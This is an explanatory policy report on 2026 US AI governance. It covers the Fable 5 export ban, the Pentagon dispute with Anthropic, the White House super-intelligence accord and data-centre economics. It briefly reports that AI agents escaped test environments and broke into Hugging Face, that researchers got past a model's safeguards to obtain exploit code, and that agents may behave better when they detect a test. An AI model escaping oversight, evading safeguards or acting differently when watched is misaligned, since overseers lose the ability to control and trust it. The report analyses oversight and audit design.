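*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. At least six attended: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The White House has not published a list of participants, and the number of models companies have submitted is not public either.

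Nolan's sources say the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but that it does not clearly define either condition. It appears to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that most worry US officials. American developers of open-weight models fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

During the review, a company's own employees may also have limited access to the model. If that stopped them from using it for research, the review would work like a 30-day version of the waiting period that Amodei wants and Sacks opposes. But it would probably delay research much less, because companies are supposed to submit models that are nearly ready to launch, and their researchers may have been using those models for months.

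Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but notes how many lasting structures and procedures it creates. Later that month another developer showed the government its new models and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners. Officials had shut down a competitor's models two weeks earlier, so the request must have been hard to refuse.

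### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. Only Fable 5's safeguards prevented ordinary users from using one of the best hacking tools in the world, so officials had good reason to take any report of a way round them seriously.

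Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. On 12 June, after officials learned of this, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use either model. He warned in the letter that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*.

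The requirement covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees (SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026)). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

On 26 June, Lutnick let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. He dropped the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July. It had more safeguards than Mythos 5 but was unavailable for longer, probably because the government could check a short list of Mythos 5 users but not the general public.

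Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as minor. Anthropic's staff gave the same tasks to older and weaker models, including some from competitors. Many found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the demonstration code. If that is correct, the government took a routine ability away from Fable 5's users while leaving it available in many other products. However, Anthropic was judging its own product, and the government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders check.

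Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. It stops the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. At a 99% block rate, somebody who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic says that whatever gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

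Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The company also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research. Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

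### Was the export ban legal?

The Commerce Department often tells companies by private letter that they need a licence for a particular export, such as chipmaking equipment for a Chinese customer. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the method is not new but calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that there was a factual basis for the worry about foreign intelligence services but questions the use of these powers on several grounds:

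- The government had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology.
- A person who uses a model over the internet never receives a copy. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised companies that such remote access was not an export. A bill in Congress would let it control remote access, which suggests that it lacked the power in June.
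- The regulation on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner in the world.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. These objections are strong, but a court may never rule on them, because judges usually dismiss a case once the government withdraws the disputed measure. The department could then send a similar letter to another company without knowing whether the first was legal.

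### The Pentagon's complaint

Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude, but its contract terms prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow any lawful use. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The department then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

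Anthropic was the first American company the government had labeled a supply chain risk, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The Pentagon argued that it couldn't rely on a supplier that might cut off service over its "ideological" views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). That is a good reason for a military to buy a different model, but a weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude in their work on the department's systems, especially since the administration was itself looking for ways to use Mythos.

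Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down one designation as unconstitutional retaliation against a critic. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic, which was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)).

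On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that somebody will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system to disrupt it or deny its use. Anthropic argued that Congress was thinking of hostile countries and other bad actors. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" to mean controlling something skilfully, with or without a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, saying that this reading makes any contractor a risk if it is willing to enforce restrictions the department thinks unreasonable.

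CCIA represents technology companies and objects to the ruling, but the concern is fair. Many software licences limit what customers may do, and a law that Congress aimed at hidden sabotage now also applies to a limit the supplier stated openly in its contract.

The exclusion that the appeals court upheld remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are not much to base a prediction on. The government was also expected to appeal against Judge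 Lin's ruling.

### Which threats lead officials to act?

One explanation is that officials will intervene against a specific threat to national security but reject general limits on what AI can do. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. The June order covers only hacking, and Lutnick named foreign intelligence services in his letter. Trump signed the order and allowed the ban, but in September he rejected slowing the whole industry.

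However, the line between a specific threat and a general limit is less clear than this suggests, because the NSA's threshold is itself a measure of capability. Officials have therefore accepted that a model can be capable enough to need special treatment, although so far that treatment is a voluntary review. They could add biological weapons to the test or make the review compulsory on the same principle, but they would need different legal powers.

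Officials have also been inconsistent about specific threats. If Anthropic's tests are right, other models that Commerce did not ban could also do what alarmed the government in June. The July escape of OpenAI's agents was much more serious than the Amazon report, but OpenAI chose on its own to pause training afterward.

The law explains part of this difference. Officials have been most willing to act where an existing law seemed to fit, and none fits the danger that most worries Amodei. Export controls suit a finished product with users abroad, but they are of little use when an American company loses control of an unreleased model on its own servers.

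The Pentagon dispute doesn't fit the explanation at all, because Anthropic wanted tighter limits than the government did. In both disputes, though, officials insisted that they, not the company, should decide who may use a powerful model and for what. That position is hard to reconcile with Sacks's view that companies should decide how careful to be.

### The price of acting fast

Lutnick acted three days after Fable 5's release. Congress could not have passed a law in that time, and Biden's officials had spent four months on their proposed reporting rule without finishing it. If the bypass had been as dangerous as officials feared, a delay of even a few weeks could have been disastrous.

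But no developer knew beforehand what would lead to a ban or what it would have to fix to end one. Nearly two years of working with government testers did not protect Anthropic. Just Security reports that some people suspected the administration of singling Anthropic out because of the Pentagon dispute. No evidence of this has emerged. Without published reasons, though, the government can't easily disprove the suspicion, and other companies may conclude that criticising the administration is risky.

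Secrecy also creates chances for favouritism. The warning about Fable 5 came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also builds its own models. Amazon had little to gain from a ban, but the next warning might come from a company that would benefit from one. Under the June order, officials also help choose which organisations get a powerful model early, a valuable advantage for a security firm or a bank.

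Critics with different politics object to this. Nolan reports that Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, complains of a "de facto licensing regime" that could be more arbitrary than Biden's policy. Trahan, the Democratic co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do the work where people can see and question it.

A published standard would help with many of these problems. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, which would score a bypass on four points:

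- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how easily somebody could turn it into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score very low on the first point. If the government had adopted such a scale before June, Lutnick would have had to show that the bypass was severe enough to justify a ban, or explain why he was acting anyway. But the government should set the levels itself, because companies selling the models have a reason to call every bypass minor.

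Officials could follow a published standard and still act quickly. Congress could let them block a model immediately but require them to give written reasons within a few days. The ban would expire after a few weeks unless a judge extended it. The judge's approval would matter more than the expiry date, because officials can keep renewing an emergency order, as Wright has with the Campbell coal plant.

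## What did the September 2026 accord commit companies to?

On 29 September 2026, 17 days after Amodei called for slower AI development, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to control what their models do, to have outsiders check those controls, and to make their boards responsible for getting faults fixed. They did not promise to slow development, and no agency is responsible for enforcing the commitments they made.

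### The lunch at the White House

Amodei, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI signed the accord, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump also signed it. Altman was giving a speech at OpenAI's developer conference that day.

The accord was Zuckerberg's idea. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reports that it grew out of a conversation he had with Johnson when they sat next to each other at the state dinner for Xi the week before. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the lunch, and Huang gathered support among the guests. Both men oppose a coordinated slowdown, which helps explain why the accord doesn't mention one.

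Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, came to the lunch. Both companies build their own models and supply much of the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Nvidia signed, but it mainly sells chips and the promises concern companies that train and deploy frontier models, so its signature adds less than it seems to.

The companies agreed only to meet regularly and update their safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that he also expected the companies to police each other, but nothing in the accord's text lets one company inspect another. Johnson's description of the accord as "a statement of principles" is more accurate than Trump's.

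Earlier that day, Trump had ruled out anything stronger. While launching a government chatbot, he said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI and promised not to support calls for guardrails. Opponents in the Senate blocked an AI safety bill the same day.

He also used the occasion to promote data centres. NPR reports that he said the executives had agreed to give local schools more money or help to reduce energy costs, so data centres were "going to be very popular". He suggested that companies would have to build overseas if people kept opposing them. TechSpot reports that he also said communities should object only if they want to "end up being backwards and poor". The accord itself contains no promises to communities.

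### A new name for AI

That afternoon Trump signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), an executive order that directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in letters, reports and websites. He had complained that the word "artificial" made the technology sound "fake". He also asked Congress to write the new term into law, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

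The order makes the debate harder to follow but doesn't change what any company has to do. Sanders and Casar want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, while the government now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, including spam filters. Lawyers will need both terms, because acts of Congress still refer to artificial intelligence and a president can't rewrite them by order. The accord has the new name in its title, but its promises are about frontier models.

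### Four layers of checks

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out what each company agreed to have:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially around cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. It makes sure that its models don't hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
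2. **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation makes its own assessment of whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

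Trump's June order deals only with models' hacking abilities shortly before release. On paper, the accord also covers training, biological and chemical threats, and alignment. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) links the accord's wording on hacking to the incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed over the summer.

But the signatories left the most important details open. They set no threshold for what counts as a frontier model, whereas California's law sets one at 10²⁶ operations. They also set no deadline for hiring an auditor or forming a committee. A company that finds a fault has to fix it, but the accord doesn't specify how soon or whether training has to stop in the meantime.

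The phrase "operating as intended" is a bigger weakness, because the company decides what counts as intended. If a developer designs a monitor to catch 80% of its agents' attempts to leave a test environment, and it does, an auditor could approve the monitor even though it misses one attempt in five.

According to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), the signatories already had several of these safeguards. OpenAI set up a board committee on safety in 2024 with the power to delay releases. It also had a mechanism for keeping models off the internet during testing, but the model that broke into Hugging Face got around it. Basu describes a New York Times report, published on the day of the lunch, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the break-ins. Neither the safeguards nor the warnings stopped OpenAI's agents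 from escaping. An outside auditor might have made the warnings harder to ignore, particularly one who could report them outside the company.

### How company accounts get audited

An American company listed on a stock exchange must publish yearly accounts audited by an outside accounting firm. The auditors check the company's figures against detailed public rules, so two auditors should treat the same sale in much the same way. They can't own shares in the company, and the law bars them from selling it certain other services. They are hired by independent directors rather than by the managers whose figures they check.

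Auditors examine contracts and bank records and interview staff. A manager who deliberately misleads them breaks the law. The company publishes the auditors' opinion with its accounts. If the auditors couldn't get enough evidence, they have to say so, and regulators generally won't accept the accounts. A chief executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. A public board inspects the audit firms.

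Congress added many of these rules in 2002, after Arthur Andersen had approved Enron's books. Accounting already had written standards and professional auditors, but these weren't enough when the auditor depended on its client for money.

| What makes an audit effective | Company accounts | The accord |
|---|---|---|
| A standard | Detailed public rules | None yet; the companies will meet to develop standards |
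| An independent auditor | The law defines independence, and independent directors hire the firm | Yes, but with no definition of independence |
| Access to evidence | Broad, and misleading an auditor is illegal | Not specified |
| Publication | The auditors' opinion appears every year | Not required |
| Penalties | Fines, professional bans and prison | None |

The companies could build their standard on an existing framework. Deutscher points to one for AI safety audits that the start-up AIUC released in 2025, with advice from several AI companies and more than 250 executives at large firms. AIUC wrote it mainly for businesses that use AI agents, so it would need much more on what can go wrong during the training of a frontier model.

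Auditors also work from samples, which suit accounts better than AI agents. If an auditor checks 60 randomly chosen payments and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the payments contain one, since 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.046. That is often enough for accounts, where a few small mistakes don't change the totals much.

An AI company whose agents carry out a million tasks a day needs a failure rate much lower than 5%, which would mean 50,000 failures a day. To be 95% confident that fewer than one task in 10,000 gets past the controls, an auditor would have to check about 30,000 tasks and find no failures. Even then, there could be up to 100 failures a day, and a single failure can do serious damage. Agents may also behave better when they can detect a test. An auditor of frontier models would therefore have to attack the controls deliberately as well as check ordinary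 records, and would need far more access than the accord guarantees.

### Can anyone enforce it?

Trump's signature doesn't make the accord law, though he compared it to a constitution. A public promise can still have legal consequences. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls when none had, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. Shareholders in a listed company such as Meta could sue if a false statement about its safety checks cost them money. These laws work best against plain lies. A company that promised "robust" controls could usually argue that it had kept its promise, because the word is so vague.

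California law offers a more direct way to make the accord's promise of an outside audit binding. If a large developer copied that promise into its published safety framework, SB 53 would legally require the developer to keep it. SB 53 is one of the state laws that the Trump administration wants to override.

### The Super Intelligence Force

At the lunch, Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord and suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Duster (2026) in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*. Clayton leads it with Ferguson of the FTC, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and government personnel director Scott Kupor. Vance and Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026)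 in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

Clayton knows how audits work because he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices company accounts, from 2017 to 2020. But the Force has no budget or legal authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Trump gave it the job of coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, which is very different from checking whether a company such as Meta has hired a competent auditor. Its stated aim is for the United States to "continue to lead the world" in AI, according to *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

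Ferguson has more power in his other job at the FTC, which can compel companies to hand over documents. Neither the Force nor an auditor under the accord can do that. Stan reports that the FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over agents that escaped from their test environments. Investigating METR may, however, make other organisations hesitate to work as outside evaluators, a role for which a company might hire METR.

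The accord set up no register of auditors, and a company doesn't have to name its auditor or publish the audit results. It could therefore hire a bad auditor, or none, without the public finding out. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but Amodei had promised that before the accord. In November, OpenAI published its ideas for limiting capabilities, but these don't show whether its present controls work. A new safety framework from Google or Meta wouldn't show that the accord had changed anything either, since California already requires one.

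### What happened to the promises of 2023

The White House has tried this before. On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

- test models internally and externally before release;
- share information about risks with each other and with governments;
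- protect unreleased model weights from theft;
- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- report publicly on what their models can do and where they fall short;
- put a priority on research into risks to society;
- use advanced AI to help with major social problems.

Five of the accord's six signatories, all except Musk's xAI, had made the 2023 commitments, which included public reporting and sharing information with governments. The accord includes neither, but it goes further on oversight within the company, with its auditors and board committee.

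Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on how well they had kept their commitments. They broke each commitment into specific actions and gave a company credit for each action they found public evidence of. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average score was only a little over half.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%. This weakness is worrying because much of the American lead over China depends on keeping weights secret.

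These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. Companies have a good reason not to describe their security in detail, because doing so would help a thief. The researchers also had to decide what some vague promises required. Several of the 2023 promises applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that never built one could fairly argue that it had little to report.

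The study also cannot show whether the promises changed the signatories' behaviour, because it did not compare them with similar companies that had promised nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic were already testing their models for dangerous abilities before July 2023 and would probably have continued without the promises.

Even with those limits, the study suggests that compliance with the accord will be hard to check. Two years after the first companies signed the earlier commitments, careful researchers could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised, and hardly anything on weight security. The accord will be even harder to check because it doesn't call for any public reports.

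A later promise turned out somewhat better. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the weeks before that summit, and xAI published a draft. The frameworks varied in quality, but anyone could see which companies had produced one because the agreement specified a document and a deadline.

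### A start, or a substitute for law?

The accord's clearest advantage is speed. Zuckerberg's idea became a signed document in about a week, while New York's law, signed in December 2025, does not take effect until January 2027. The companies can also update their standards at their next meeting, without waiting for a legislature to correct an outdated definition. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told NPR that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety.

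It also helps that all six competitors signed the same text, because none of them loses ground if they all pay for audits. The cost is small in any case, since a $10 million audit would take about 0.015% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at the rate it reported in August.

The signatories also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". About three months after the first companies made their 2023 commitments, Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Congress could similarly write the accord's four layers into law and add the standard, guaranteed access, publication and penalties they lack. Companies that had already signed would find it awkward to argue that the basic idea is unworkable.

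The people behind the accord disagree about whether anything should follow it. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it a start. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu takes this to mean that Sacks considers the job finished. If most policymakers in Washington agree with Sacks, the accord could delay a law by making one seem unnecessary.

Critics doubt that the companies can police themselves while racing each other. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, pointed to the hacking incidents and warned that the consequences would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only strong liability, regulation and a change in the race would reduce the risks.

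They have the better argument about serious risks, because acting on an audit may cost a company much more than the audit itself. Suppose an auditor finds, a week before a launch, that a company's monitoring misses one in five escape attempts by its agents. Fixing the monitoring would take two months, and a rival plans to release a similar model in ten days. Under the accord, the board committee should make sure the company fixes the fault, but the company could launch on time and fix it afterwards. The accord gives no official the power to delay the launch, and the public would not hear about the problem if the auditor's contract required confidentiality.

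## Do more data centres make it harder to slow down?

Trump promoted data centres at the signing of the accord. Two of the executives who signed it with him, Amodei and Musk, had just called for slower AI development. The two aims only partly conflict. New data centres let developers train larger models and run more experiments, and they leave companies with enormous bills. But companies can also use the chips to serve customers or test safeguards, and models would keep improving for some time even if all construction stopped.

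### What the chips do now

OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts of data centres at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) equates this to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip. It also estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power for serving users and the rest for research and training.

Little of the research half goes into the training runs that produce finished models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found that these runs took 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on computing for research in 2024. The shares at two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest of the research spending paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. If OpenAI's ratio was the same in 2025, final runs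 took about 5% of its computing power, other research 45% and serving users 50%. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two years and treats spending as a measure of computing done.

Anthropic reported that safety work took about 6% of its research computing in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, and research carried out by AI took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

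AI chips also have users other than frontier developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest ran smaller companies' models, social media feeds, image generators and much else.

### How computing power sets the pace

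Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. That growth eventually requires new data centres, but not always immediately. The 100-day run of 10²⁷ operations described earlier would occupy about 290,000 H100s. OpenAI had about six times that many at the end of 2025, so it could already have trained a larger model by taking chips away from users and experiments.

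More chips also speed up the search for better training methods. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt for how the two inputs combine:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

In this formula, labour includes work done by AI. If a lab quadruples its research computing with the same labour, the formula implies that progress is about 1.9 times as fast. If AI multiplies the labour by ten and the lab adds no chips, progress is about 3.5 times as fast. With both changes, it is about 6.6 times as fast. So a shortage of chips would considerably slow research done by AI, but not stop it.

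The formula may overstate how much labour contributes. If every worthwhile experiment needs a fixed number of chips, ten times as many researchers will mostly be waiting for chips. Tom's Hardware describes the debate as unsettled. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, thinks a shortage of computing power might not slow a runaway process until its late stages. Epoch AI replies that if labour and computing power can't replace each other, progress from software alone stalls.

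The best evidence on how this works inside a company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, staffing and computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speedup to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain it.

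The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative.

METR's finding seems to suggest that data centres matter little, but METR's point about training computation doesn't cover the chips used for experiments. Tadepalli points out that a lab has good reason to buy more of these chips when its researchers become more productive. When he allows for the growth in chips for experiments, AI's share of the speedup falls below half. He concludes that rules should restrict computing power for research.

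Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives another reason to think chips already act as a brake. She works at METR but did not work on the report. Her reasoning has four steps:

1. A model's capability depends on the computation that goes into training it, multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods.
2. If capability improves twice as fast and training computation grows as before, methods must be improving two to three times as fast.
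3. Labour is only one of two roughly equal inputs to better methods, so it must have sped up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
4. Easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, so the speedup needed today is perhaps tenfold.

If that is right, models would improve only twice as fast when researchers work ten times as fast. With a large supply of new chips, models would improve more than twice as fast, though still less than ten times as fast.

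### Progress without new buildings

Stopping data centre construction would not stop progress, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods halve the computing power a model needs every eight months, which would be equivalent to having 2.8 times as many chips each year. Combined with fivefold yearly growth in training computation, this would increase effective computation 14-fold each year.

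If training computation stopped growing but methods kept improving at the same rate, effective computation would grow 2.8-fold a year instead of 14-fold. On the logarithmic scale researchers usually use for such growth, that is about two fifths of the former speed (ln 2.8 ÷ ln 14 ≈ 0.39). The true figure could be lower, because developers find better methods by running experiments on chips, or higher, because AI is taking over more of the research.

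Running models is also becoming more efficient. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power did nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. This gives users more for their money, but it also lets every lab run more AI researchers in the same data centre.

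### Who pays while the chips wait?

Data centre builders are borrowing a growing share of the money they spend. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports that capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet should pass $800 billion in 2026 and exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. The companies make up the difference with leases, joint ventures and private loans. The lenders rely on rent from a few tenants, including some of the companies that would have to slow AI development.

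Anthropic is one of those tenants. *Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX's AI Profit* (Parekh, 2026) reports, from the company's draft prospectus, that its bill for computing power could reach $750 billion in the coming years, including up to $150 billion still under negotiation. Spread over ten years, that would be $75 billion a year, more than its annualised revenue in August 2026 ($65 billion). A company with commitments like these needs its sales to grow quickly, and better models are the most reliable way it has found to increase them. That need for growth is a stronger reason to expect conflict than anything about the chips themselves.

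A short wait, though, costs less than these totals suggest. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, roughly two thirds of it for computers and other IT equipment. If the owner writes off the whole amount over five years, the campus costs $8.2 billion a year, or about $22 million a day. Sixty idle days would waste about $1.3 billion and 90 days about $2 billion. (At a price of $50 billion, the range would be $1.6 billion to $2.5 billion.)

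Five years is a reasonable life for chips, but buildings, substations and cooling last longer. If the owner writes off the roughly $13 billion spent on those parts over 20 years, the yearly cost falls to around $6.3 billion.

| What stands idle | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| The whole campus, everything written off over five years | $1.3 billion | $2.0 billion |
| The whole campus, buildings and power equipment written off over 20 years | $1.0 billion | $1.5 billion |
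| Half the campus, on the same terms, if all research stops but users keep their service | $0.5 billion | $0.8 billion |

These sums leave out interest, which at 6% on the full price would add about $400 million if the whole campus sat idle for 60 days. They also leave out the profit the company would have made.

Even the lowest row is far too high for Amodei's proposed wait, because a lab can use the chips to serve customers or run research with the previous model, which Gould and Bostock describe as only slightly behind. The wait would slow the lab's research somewhat, but it need not leave any chips idle.

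A company with spare chips in 2026 could also have rented them out. Prices for an hour of chip time had risen by about 30% by May, and xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of another for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. Rental income makes slowing down cheaper for one company but may do nothing for safety, because a lab that slowed alone could rent its chips to the competitor that overtook it. A rule that applied to every frontier developer would prevent that, and the chips would have to be used to serve customers or for research the rule allowed.

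### How much does the economy depend on construction?

If growth and share prices depended heavily on building data centres, any government would find it hard to support a slowdown in AI development. In 2025, growth seemed to depend on it very heavily. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that without data centres and information technology, the American economy would have grown at an annual rate of just 0.1% in the first half of that year (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*).

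That calculation removed one kind of spending and left everything else unchanged. A year later, *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) used the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy to estimate how large GDP would have been without the boom, which is a more useful question. By the third quarter of 2026, data-centre spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend but had raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

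Imports explain most of the difference. An American company that buys a $30,000 chip from Taiwan adds $30,000 to investment, but statisticians subtract the same amount as an import, so GDP does not change. Furman assumes 75% of the extra spending went on imports. The boom also came when the economy was near full employment, so in the model the Federal Reserve keeps interest rates higher, and people build fewer houses.

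The rise in share prices had about as large an effect, by leading households that own shares to spend more. Together, the two effects raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Seven companies accounted for around two fifths of the increase in the value of American listed companies since ChatGPT launched.

In the model, if construction fell back to its trend and the AI share gains vanished, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. Furman says this would be nothing like a recession, but stresses that the estimate comes from just one model. A crash could do more damage than this estimate suggests if borrowers failed to repay the loans that Van Nieuwerburgh describes.

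A slowdown in frontier development would be a much smaller shock than that, because companies would still need data centres to serve their users. The country would also lose little of the output it already gets from AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that AI's effects on overall productivity appear small so far. The larger economic loss would be the delay to future gains, which nobody can measure yet.

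Investors would still complain, because share prices depend on expected profits, not this year's GDP. But Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its own short waits. So share prices give politicians a reason to avoid an abrupt halt, but only a weak reason to avoid a modest limit on the speed of AI development.

### The companies ask for both

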